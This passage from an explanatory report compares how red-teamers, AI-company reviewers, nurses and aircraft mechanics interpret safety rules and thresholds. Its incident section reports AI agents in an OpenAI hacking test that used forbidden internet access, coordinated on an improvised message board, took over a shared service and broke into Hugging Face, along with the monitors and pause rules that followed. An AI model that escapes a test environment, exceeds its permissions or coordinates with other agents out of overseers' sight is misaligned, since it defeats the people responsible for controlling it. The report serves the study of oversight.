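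Google researchers later tried more prescriptive instructions. For *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model in January 2024. A program generated a separate instruction for each conversation, specifying one rule from a content policy that the person should try to make the model break, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. People still chose their own topic.

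The red-teamers' conversations followed their instructions closely. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples from several exercises by theme, about 25% of the conversations from their own exercise fell into a group concerned mainly with gender bias, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up about 21% of Anthropic's sample and 1% of theirs. The wording of the instructions is probably the main reason for these differences, but not the only one, because the two exercises also used different people and models. The problems the organisers asked for weren't necessarily the ones that bothered users. Among conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable, the largest group, about 30%, was about advice and recommendations, a theme that hardly appeared in either exercise.

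Weidinger and colleagues also planned for disagreement. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave another rating. The team kept all three ratings, so readers can see where the rule itself was in dispute.

### How red-teamers decide what counts as harm

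*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews that show what people do when nobody has settled the matter for them. The 22 interviewees create or reuse the prompt collections that much red-teaming relies on. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry.

Interviewees who reused a collection of prompts usually adopted its definition of harm too. Those who built their own picked categories from published taxonomies, or collected real conversations and sorted them. Interviewees rarely questioned a definition once it was part of a collection, but some changed what their tests covered based on personal judgement. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used collection because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Another concentrated on illegal suggestions because he considered fake news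 about celebrities less severe.

Published studies also rely on other people's definitions of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or used an automated evaluator to decide what counted as harmful.

Some cases were hard even for people who had a definition. Two interviewees couldn't decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has violated copyright. A researcher working abroad was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Others had trouble with answers that began with a refusal and then gave harmful information.

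Another interviewee raised the case of a model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with wrong or fictional ones. This is a failure if "harmful" describes the model's willingness to help, but the answer may be harmless if the word describes the danger to the public. Wan and colleagues faced the same choice in their guidelines for labelling responses, and they resolved it by severity. For weapons and hacking, an answer counted as harmful if it complied with the request, even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm, so an obvious joke didn't qualify.

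Their annotator still had trouble applying the guidelines, because doing so depended on what the annotator could check. A programmer can tell whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Ganguli and colleagues had a similar worry about crowdworkers who rated answers on weapons and drugs without knowing chemistry. More precise wording doesn't solve this. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming language models, although one pointed out that judging some answers requires a professional.

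Most security flaws are easier to define than harms such as bias, which *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a 2025 report on work at Microsoft, describes as more subjective and harder to measure. The report also argues that most safety research assumes a hostile user and overlooks accidental failures. Red-teamers told to "attack" a model may therefore overlook harm to someone who asks an innocent question.

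Employers can also narrow the scope of red-teaming without defining harm. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or related work in China. One interviewee tested a system that writes comments under posts on a large social media platform. Each of the four people on the team had a list of keywords to monitor, and they discussed only those keywords, so no one was responsible for harmful comments that used none of them.

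When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and varied. One participant named teenagers, another named people who are easily misled, and a third named only the customers of the company's shopping platform. These differences matter because a reply that is harmless to an adult shopper could harm a 13-year-old.

Managers sometimes decided the scope themselves. One red-teamer at an outside contractor described getting a model to produce false reports of weather disasters. The managers at first thought the material might work as social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the red-teamer said, referring to the people who defend the system.

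## Incident reports in which AI monitors had to decide whether to escalate

Public accounts of two incidents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describe in unusual detail how people decided whether a warning was serious enough to escalate. In June 2025, OpenAI reviewed the account of a user whose conversations involved gun violence, and banned the user without telling the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. In June 2026, on-call staff let a test of AI agents continue after a security alert. The next month, agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

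The staff in both cases were doing their jobs, which makes the cases more realistic than a workshop or a simulated red-teaming exercise. But most of the details come from OpenAI, which was answering to ministers, courts and the public at the time, and the accounts don't include the staff's own explanations.

### One review, two thresholds

In a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether the account "warranted referral to law enforcement". OpenAI found a policy violation and closed the account. On the referral, O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

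Each word in that threshold can exclude a case. A reviewer might find a detailed plan but doubt that the user means it, or find a sincere wish to kill people but no plan. "Imminent" could mean within hours or within weeks. O'Leary doesn't define the terms or explain which condition the account failed to meet. If "imminent" referred to how soon an attack would happen, the reviewers may have applied the threshold correctly, because the attack was still eight months away. The fault would then lie with the threshold rather than with how they interpreted it.

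OpenAI described its practice differently in a public post later in 2025. According to Gizmodo's summary, reviewers could report someone to the police if they determined that the person was an imminent threat to others. This wording seems broader than the letter's, because a person can be a threat without having a plan. It also allows reviewers to make a report but doesn't require them to.

There is less public information about what the reviewers saw. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the account was detected by systems that scan for misuse such as furthering violent activities. According to one of the lawsuits described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". That label covers activity as well as planning, so it doesn't prove that the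 software had found a plan. But it suggests that the reviewers had to decide whether "planning" meant the same thing in the label as in the threshold.

The ban also made it harder to revisit the decision, because OpenAI could gather no new evidence from the closed account. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system for detecting people who return after a ban. The ban may therefore have cut off evidence that would have justified escalating the case.

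### Dropping target, means and timing

O'Leary also wrote that, several months before the letter, OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its referral criteria "more flexible". Reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user didn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new protocol.

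The same account was judged under two versions of the criteria with different results, but the change in wording may not explain the difference. Whoever made the second judgement knew that the user had gone on to kill eight people, and O'Leary was writing two days after four Canadian ministers had met the company to demand action. A fairer test of the wording would mix the June 2025 conversations with similar ones and give them to reviewers who didn't recognise the case.

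If the change came several months before the letter, the looser criteria were probably in force before the attack, while OpenAI still had a record of the banned account. O'Leary doesn't mention whether anyone rechecked accounts that reviewers had decided not to refer under the old criteria. If a company applies a new threshold only to new cases, its earlier decisions stand, including any it would now consider wrong.

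OpenAI's April 2026 post *Our commitment to community safety* describes the newer procedure in more detail. Trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, suggests that the user may commit violence, needs a more detailed review or can be dismissed. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

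This threshold is based on risk, which reviewers have to estimate, whereas the one in the letter was based on planning, which they can look for in the text of a conversation. OpenAI has therefore moved from something like a rule towards a standard, and has brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help apply it to difficult cases.

Both versions use the word "imminent", though, which is the part of the wording that least fits an attack eight months away. It's hard to tell from the published wording why the account would now qualify. The structured criteria, which the post doesn't list, may explain it, or reviewers may read "imminent" more loosely than they used to.

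### Who made the decision

In a column on the case in *AI & Law*, the Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026) counts seven lawsuits against OpenAI from victims and families in April 2026, another 30 in September, and a separate one from the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that management decided only to suspend the account. Their account differs from the one above, which suggests that reviewers were interpreting an unclear threshold.

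The September lawsuits go further, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendations (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of safety. OpenAI denies the claims. Speaking for the company, Jason Kwon told reporters it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him (Claims Journal, 2026).

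If the plaintiffs are right, the wording of the threshold explains fairly little, because the people who read the conversations thought the police should know and the outcome depended on who had the final say. If OpenAI is right, the outcome depended on the threshold. Investigators and managers may also have sincerely read "credible and imminent" differently, with the managers' reading prevailing because they were more senior. Messages from the time could help distinguish between these accounts, and Jung notes that the plaintiffs are demanding internal records of the decision.

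According to Jung, OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and didn't notify the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for failing to alert the police, although an apology isn't an admission of legal liability. Jung treats as unproven how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral and whether a referral would have prevented the attack, all of which remain in dispute.

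The courts haven't settled these questions. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its lawyers argued that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In early December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The judge had most of the redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

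On 7 December, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company mainly argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. OpenAI contrasted its position with that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals describe the chatbot's behaviour and don't show which conversations the reviewers saw in June 2025.

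A court that accepts the argument about duty may not need to examine how the reviewers read the threshold. Jung argues that if a case goes ahead, the court will have to consider whether the threshold itself was good enough, because a company's internal criteria don't determine what the law requires of it. A reviewer could therefore apply the procedure perfectly and still take part in a decision that a court finds negligent.

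### The case against a lower threshold

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in March 2026 that lowering OpenAI's threshold for referring people to the police would harm users' privacy and flood the police with reports. Referral decisions are difficult because very few of the many people who write about violence commit it.

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 users a year who write about shooting people, and ten of them will go on to do it. With a strict threshold, the reviewers refer 100 users to the police, including four of the future attackers. With a looser one, they refer 3,000, including eight. They identify four more attackers with the looser threshold, but they also send the police 2,896 more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. If the police can't investigate 3,000 people properly, they might catch fewer attackers than they would with the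 strict threshold.

The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published too little to replace them with real ones. In a post on 30 October 2026, it reported "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". That is a little more than two a day, which seems low for a service with users all over the world. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post doesn't break the total down by country, give a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many referrals led to arrests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the more flexible criteria led to more referrals, or to better ones.

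OpenAI claimed that the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil. He was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

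The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for something he would never have done. We also can't learn much from it about the third quarter. If the 54 days ended on 13 August, they began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter started.

Privacy law makes the reviewers' decision harder. Jung explains that if a Korean company voluntarily gives a user's conversations to investigators, it could face a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to qualify for an exception under Korea's data protection law. This is a legal version of Dekker's double bind, because the company risks being accused of negligence if it stays silent and of violating privacy if it reports. Jung also notes that, perversely, a company that screens conversations for danger may take on more responsibility than one that doesn't.

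Lower thresholds would also give reviewers more borderline cases to investigate and less time for each one, unless OpenAI hired more people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that already can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face incident

The second case is about stopping an AI system instead of reporting a user. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test its models' full hacking ability. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records several times when staff noticed something odd before the break-in of 11 to 13 July 2026.

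| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and internet access that the rules didn't allow | Not described |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
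| 5 July | An alert after a shared service had failed, and signs that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs |
| 7 July | The repaired service was back in use | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, followed by evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the hacking tests and informed Hugging Face |

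The advice on 27 June is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The test offered an innocent explanation for the scanning, and the scanning did come from the test. But the staff still had to decide whether it stayed within the test's limits. Gurses and colleagues, in their hospital scheme, call this kind of uncertainty exception ambiguity.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. But OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. They were dealing with a damaged service, and the hacking tests resumed the next day.

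OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". A security engineer might regard messages between agents as a research curiosity, and a researcher might regard forbidden internet access as a matter for security. Each could reasonably assume that escalating it was someone else's job. This is only a plausible reading, because the published account doesn't include what the staff thought.

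It's also unclear whether stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. Staff could have stopped it, made repairs and started again. They did roughly that in early July, and agents reached the public internet the day after the tests resumed. The sighting in May was perhaps a better opportunity, because the agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while the first one existed. An investigation then might have led OpenAI to change the training as well as repair the service.

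OpenAI itself concludes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In this passage it doesn't single out the advice of 27 June or accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

### Whether there was a rule for stopping a test

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the company's account of 27 June doesn't mention it or cite any other written criterion for stopping a test. The phrase "was not required" could mean that the staff consulted a rule and found that its conditions weren't met, or that no rule covered the situation.

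The second interpretation is more likely, given what OpenAI has changed since. It is adding a protocol to the plan for misalignment, which means AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams have to take part, and who may pause a test or approve its return. Its examples of triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and coordination by 27 June, so similar triggers would probably have applied if they had existed. (Whether the models had also reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework was a separate question, and not one for on-call staff.)

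OpenAI's automated monitors now read models' actions and the reasoning they write as they work, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to let it continue, which probably makes a pause more likely when people are unsure, tired or waiting for a colleague to reply.

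The rule is still open to interpretation. The alert on 27 June correctly identified network scanning, which came from a test. One responder could call this a false positive because there was no outside attacker, while another could call it a true positive because agents were scanning a network. The rule also refers to "the relevant activity", which could mean a single run or every test that uses the same service. And it isn't clear whether a team that is "expected" to pause may decide not to.

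OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped only if someone had acted on the page. On 27 June, staff received an alert and traced it to the right source, but the test continued. The rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the additional monitoring.

Responders also need a way to carry out a rule. Without the right tools, a responder who decides to pause might spend hours working out which machines to switch off. The technical report describes tools under development that would let responders find and halt tests across the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, on 9 November the company announced Control Room, which it describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

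### Decisions that leave no report

Both incidents became public because they ended badly. Staff at AI companies presumably also decide not to escalate many warnings that turn out to be harmless, and nobody writes a technical report about those. If on-call staff had let 200 tests continue after similar alerts and only one had caused trouble, the public would read only about that one, and the staff would look careless. The same report would be much more damning if there had been only three such alerts. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many there were.

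A collection of incidents in which people failed to escalate will also nearly always suggest that thresholds should be lower. Incident reports rarely record the harms of escalating too often, such as cancelled tests, police visits to people who were writing fiction, and reviewers who stop taking alerts seriously.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because a warning looks clearer to people who know what followed. Readers today learn of the May sighting from a document about a break-in at another company. The team that saw it didn't have that context, and may have had several other strange results to deal with that week. Similarly, a conversation about guns reads differently once the reader knows that its author killed eight people. A fair judgement has to rely on what people knew at the time. That doesn't excuse every decision, since the staff on 27 June knew that agents were communicating in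 a way nobody had intended.

In October 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents of models acting without permission, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). This would improve the record a little by adding less severe cases, but it would still leave out false alarms.

To estimate how often overseers get these decisions right, a company would need to record every decision not to escalate, and the reasons for it, before anyone knows the outcome. It could then have outsiders review a random sample without telling them how each case ended. Jung similarly recommends, for legal reasons, that companies keep a tamper-proof record of the grounds for each decision and the chain of approval.

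## Direct observation of hospital staff applying safety protocols

Incident reports contain little about shifts on which nothing goes wrong. Hospital researchers have recorded many of these shifts by following nurses and doctors and noting what they did with a protocol, whatever the outcome. Staff usually knew they were being watched, which probably made them more careful, so observers probably saw fewer departures from protocol than normally occur. The comparison with AI oversight is limited because nurses do much of the work themselves and can see the patient, whereas an overseer often sees only the system's output.

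### What counts as sedation

Hospital staff described the five kinds of ambiguity in interviews that Gurses and colleagues first reported in 2008. The interviews took place in surgical intensive care units, and the guidelines were for preventing pneumonia from ventilators, bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, urinary infections from catheters, and infected surgical wounds.

Clay-Williams and colleagues retell several of the problems. Before staff can test whether a patient needs less help from the ventilator, someone has to reduce the sedation, and sometimes the previous shift hadn't done it. Staff complied less when they were confused about who was responsible for a task or who could make a decision. Complicated instructions were hard to follow on a busy unit. Staff also had no shared view of what to do when their experience with a particular patient suggested the recommended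 treatment would be wrong.

The interviewees said units could reduce the uncertainty by teaching staff what was expected of them, spelling out who did what, displaying each patient's status under a guideline, and using standardised orders and decision-support software. Staff would probably still have to judge exceptions for themselves, because none of these measures obviously covers them. The interviews couldn't show whether the measures worked, and the researchers recommended testing them.

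Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, spent 47 hours observing staff in three intensive care units in the eastern United States. They also interviewed ten nurses and seven respiratory therapists, the specialists who adjust ventilators. They studied a protocol called Wake Up and Breathe, which shortened patients' time on ventilators and reduced deaths in clinical trials. A nurse first stops the patient's sedation to see whether they can tolerate being awake, and a therapist then withdraws the ventilator's support to see whether they can breathe alone. The researchers never saw staff carry out the protocol as the medical literature describes.

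The wording was part of the problem. Staff disagreed about whether they had to stop sedation completely or could leave "a touch of sedation" for comfort, and about which drugs counted. Fentanyl relieves pain and also sedates, but one nurse had always been told that "fentanyl isn't sedation". Another did not consider a breathing trial on fentanyl a true trial. A nurse who stops one sedative but leaves the fentanyl running may sincerely believe that the first step is complete, and so reinterpret the protocol without noticing. This could keep the patient on the ventilator longer, because sedation can suppress breathing and cause the patient to fail the trial.

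Staff were also short of time, which a better definition of "sedation" wouldn't have fixed. The two steps take an hour to an hour and a half, and staff are supposed to finish them before the doctors' rounds at about nine. Nurses start at seven, spend half an hour on the handover, and then have medicines to give and patients to assess. One or two therapists cover the whole unit. Nurses were reluctant to stop sedation without knowing when a therapist would come, because the patient might lie awake and distressed with a tube in their throat.

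When staff weren't sure whether a patient was eligible, they tended to do the jobs they were sure about and ask the doctor during rounds. By then they had often missed the chance for that day. Yildirim and colleagues describe this as closer to procrastination than to resistance. An unclear instruction can therefore lead to no decision, which an auditor could easily mistake for disobedience.

### Workarounds for equipment that doesn't fit the job

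Many departures from protocol have little to do with unclear wording. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied a procedure whose central steps are plain: scan the drug, scan the patient's wristband, then give the drug. A computer compares the scans with the prescription and raises an alert if they don't match.

Between 2003 and 2006, the researchers shadowed 31 nurses and made 62 structured observations at two hospitals. They also interviewed staff at five hospitals, sat in on meetings, and analysed a month of computer logs from four hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround, including these:

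| What staff did | Why | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a drug without scanning the wristband | The band was missing or damaged, or the patient was asleep | Wrong patient |
| Took the scanner into the room and left the computer cart outside | The cart was too big or had to stay plugged in | Wrong patient, because the nurse couldn't see the warning |
| Muted the alarms | The noise might disturb patients | Wrong patient, drug, dose or time |
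| Scanned one package several times for a dose that needed several | The packages looked the same | Wrong drug or dose |
| Recorded a full dose after giving part of one | Recording a partial dose took extra steps | Wrong dose given or recorded |

Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, clipboards or their own belts so that they could complete the required scan without going to the bedside. The log would then show a scan of the right patient's barcode even if the nurse had given the drug to someone else.

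In the logs, nurses recorded 10.3% of drug administrations without a scan confirming the drug. They went ahead without a scan confirming the patient in 4.2% of cases. The software prompted them to give a reason for each override. For more than 24,000 of the roughly 32,000 drug overrides, nurses reported that something wouldn't scan, but not whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault. For about 5,000, they reported a missing or unreadable barcode. Only three overrides had reasons such as "no need to scan", although a nurse who thought so might not admit it in a log that managers can read. Koppel and colleagues warn that the reasons nurses gave don't measure how common each cause was.

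Across all their evidence, the researchers identified 31 probable causes, from dying batteries and lost wireless connections to short staffing. Some nurses, especially those from temporary agencies, didn't know the hospital's policies. Some packages wouldn't scan because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode was covering it.

Like Karim, who had no button to pause a single agent, many of these nurses understood the rule but lacked a practical way to follow it. Rewriting or repeating the rule wouldn't have helped them. Koppel and colleagues argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it.

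The researchers didn't measure whether the workarounds hurt anyone, and list only errors that could result. But they do report evidence that scanning protects patients. Over one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient apparently led staff to change what they were doing. A patient loses that protection when staff scan a barcode on the door frame instead of the patient's wristband.

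Many years later, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, still lists interruptions, poor connections, too few working devices, and software that doesn't suit the way nurses work.

### A second check that isn't independent

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. This check is meant to catch the first nurse's mistakes, and it works best if the second nurse doesn't know what answer to expect. Suppose each nurse misses one mistake in ten. One mistake in a hundred gets past both nurses if they work independently, but one in ten does if the second nurse always accepts what the first one says.

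In 2016, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for most drugs. Nurses were not supposed to share details of the drug before or during the check, and the policy included a flow chart of what each nurse should do.

The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent double-check for 36 of them (1%). For 92.5%, they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other at least some of the information to be checked. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

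A nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "This is five milligrams for the boy in bed four, can you check it?" The colleague sees five milligrams in the syringe and agrees. This satisfies the wording of a rule that requires a second person to check. But if the prescription was for half a milligram, the colleague has confirmed only that the syringe contains what the first nurse thought it should. A person who approves an AI system's output after reading only the system's own explanation of it is in much the same position.

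The checks had no measurable benefit where the hospital required them. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, and the difference was still not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and wards. They defined errors broadly, to include departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. They also rated each error's potential harm and found no significant difference there either.

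Nurses did too few independent checks to show whether such checks are useful. The comparison is also lopsided, with 3,332 double-checked doses against 231 others, and the doses weren't assigned to the groups at random. Douglass and colleagues did use random assignment in a simulation, and their results were more favorable to double-checking. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check noticed planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. Most of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors, and in some of them the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had been worried.

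The Sydney nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, mostly lower-risk treatments such as creams and vitamins. For these 1,577 doses, the error rate was 29 per 100 with a check and 37 without, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check. Perhaps a colleague pays more attention to a nurse who is unsure than to one who needs a signature. But nurses who ask for help may also be generally more careful, and nearly all the optional checks were primed too.

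The policy described independence in detail, so vague wording is a poor explanation for the 1%. The researchers acknowledge that some nurses may not have read or fully understood it. Those who understood it and still shared the details departed from a clear requirement, even if they thought they were double-checking.

Nurses skipped or weakened checks partly because checks take time. Each one took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses also skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, crowded medication rooms, or the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses saw little risk in skipping the check.

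Workload can't explain all incomplete double-checks, though. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check. They checked the dose more than any other item, and 48% did so. No real patients were waiting, so some participants may not have known what a full double-check involved.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that policies define an independent check, require it mainly in higher-risk situations, and provide the staff and equipment it needs. The experience in Sydney suggests that defining the check will achieve little without the other two measures. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode-supported audits have improved adherence in some hospitals, but only four of the 14 studies examined such measures. Researchers often count a check as done if someone documented it, so reported adherence may rise only because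 staff sign more often.

### When the records don't match the work

The dispute over surgical checklists is about the same problem. These checklists require the operating team to pause at set points and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In an international trial published in 2009, eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

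The Canadian province of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to use surgical checklists and report how often they did. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

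Hospitals reported using the checklist in more than nine out of ten operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, replied that the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that teams weren't really using it. A hospital can report full compliance even if a nurse ticked every box while the surgeon was washing their hands.

That is plausible, and the primed checks in Sydney show how it can happen. But without observers in the operating theatres, someone could use the same reply to excuse any checklist that failed. Other explanations are possible. Ontario's patients had a lower risk of dying to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits. The 2009 trial had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement it found may have had other causes.

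Records can also make staff look worse than they are. In the intensive care units that Yildirim and colleagues visited, the software prompted staff about the breathing trial at around nine in the morning and gave them two hours to answer. If a therapist recorded a reason to postpone the trial and then did it that afternoon, the software did not count it. Nurses also had to record when a break in sedation started and when it ended. If the patient did well, there was no reason to restart the drug, so some nurses never recorded an end. Their unit's compliance score was "very low" as a result, and managers responded by retraining staff to use the software.

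A manager who relied on these figures would have praised the Sydney nurses for their double-checks and criticised intensive care nurses whose patients had successfully come off sedation.

### Adaptations that protected patients

Some hospital staff fill gaps in a protocol better than the people who wrote it. In *Beyond the hospital infection control guidelines*, Gesser-Edelsburg, Cohen and colleagues (2018) looked for such staff in two intensive care units in Jerusalem. They interviewed 82 staff, including doctors, nurses and cleaners, and observed them at work. About two-thirds described situations that the infection guidelines didn't cover or that colleagues interpreted differently. For example, staff disagreed about whether the small table outside a patient's room counted as clean and when to disinfect their phones.

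The guidelines explained how to take blood from a patient in isolation, but not how to get the sample out of the room without spreading bacteria. One nurse had worked out a method. She left the tubes on a desk near the door, took off her gloves and gown, and cleaned her hands. Then she put a hand inside a clean plastic bag, picked up the tubes through it, and turned the bag inside out over them, so that the tubes touched neither her skin nor what was now the outside of the bag. A doctor's similarly simple idea for inserting a catheter into a neck vein was to fix the ultrasound probe in place so that its cable couldn't drag across the sterile area.

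The researchers counted 14 such practices, which the hospital's infection control unit confirmed, but they didn't measure whether infections fell. They recommend that hospitals encourage staff to develop and share their own solutions instead of writing more guidelines. That seems too optimistic, because the nurses using barcodes also found creative local solutions, and some of these put patients at risk. The Jerusalem researchers looked only for good practices, so they had little chance of finding bad ones.

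The more useful difference may be that specialists reviewed the nurse's method with the bag. The method also served the guideline's purpose, while a spare barcode on a belt passes the computer's check but defeats the purpose of scanning. Some cases are harder to classify. A nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without scanning it may spare the patient a dangerous delay, but also loses a safeguard when mistakes are easy to make. Koppel and colleagues accept that workarounds can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous.

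Staff can also reinterpret a rule to protect themselves. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, mentions research on nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as one. If nurses don't report a mistake because they no longer call it an error, the hospital can't learn from it, and its error figures look better.

Good adaptations can be just as hard for managers to see. Gesser-Edelsburg and colleagues asked staff to name colleagues who had found better ways to prevent infection, and eventually identified 33 such people, including 14 whom nobody had named. Some of the people who were named turned out to be following the guidelines carefully but adding nothing new. A hospital that wants to collect its staff's best solutions would probably have to watch them work as well as ask for nominations.

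## Surveys of aircraft mechanics and an inquiry into one unclear rule

An observer who sees a worker skip a step usually has to ask the worker why. Two studies from around 2000 asked aircraft mechanics how they used the maintenance manual and why they departed from it. Like many AI overseers, mechanics work from written procedures and sign a record when they finish, but the comparison is loose because mechanics mostly repair machines rather than monitor them.

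### What technicians said as they finished a task

McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000), in *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, studied four companies that work under European aviation rules. When technicians came back from an aircraft or returned the task card for a job, the researchers gave them a questionnaire asking whether they had consulted the official procedure in the manual, whether they had followed it and, if not, why not. They collected 286 responses.

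About a third (34%) had not followed it. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker way (43%). The paper gives no percentage for unclear instructions, but it reports that technicians who consulted the manual and still departed from it were significantly more likely to say that the task card or the necessary steps were unclear. They were also more likely to have used guesswork or trial and error, or to have wanted a maintenance history that wasn't available.

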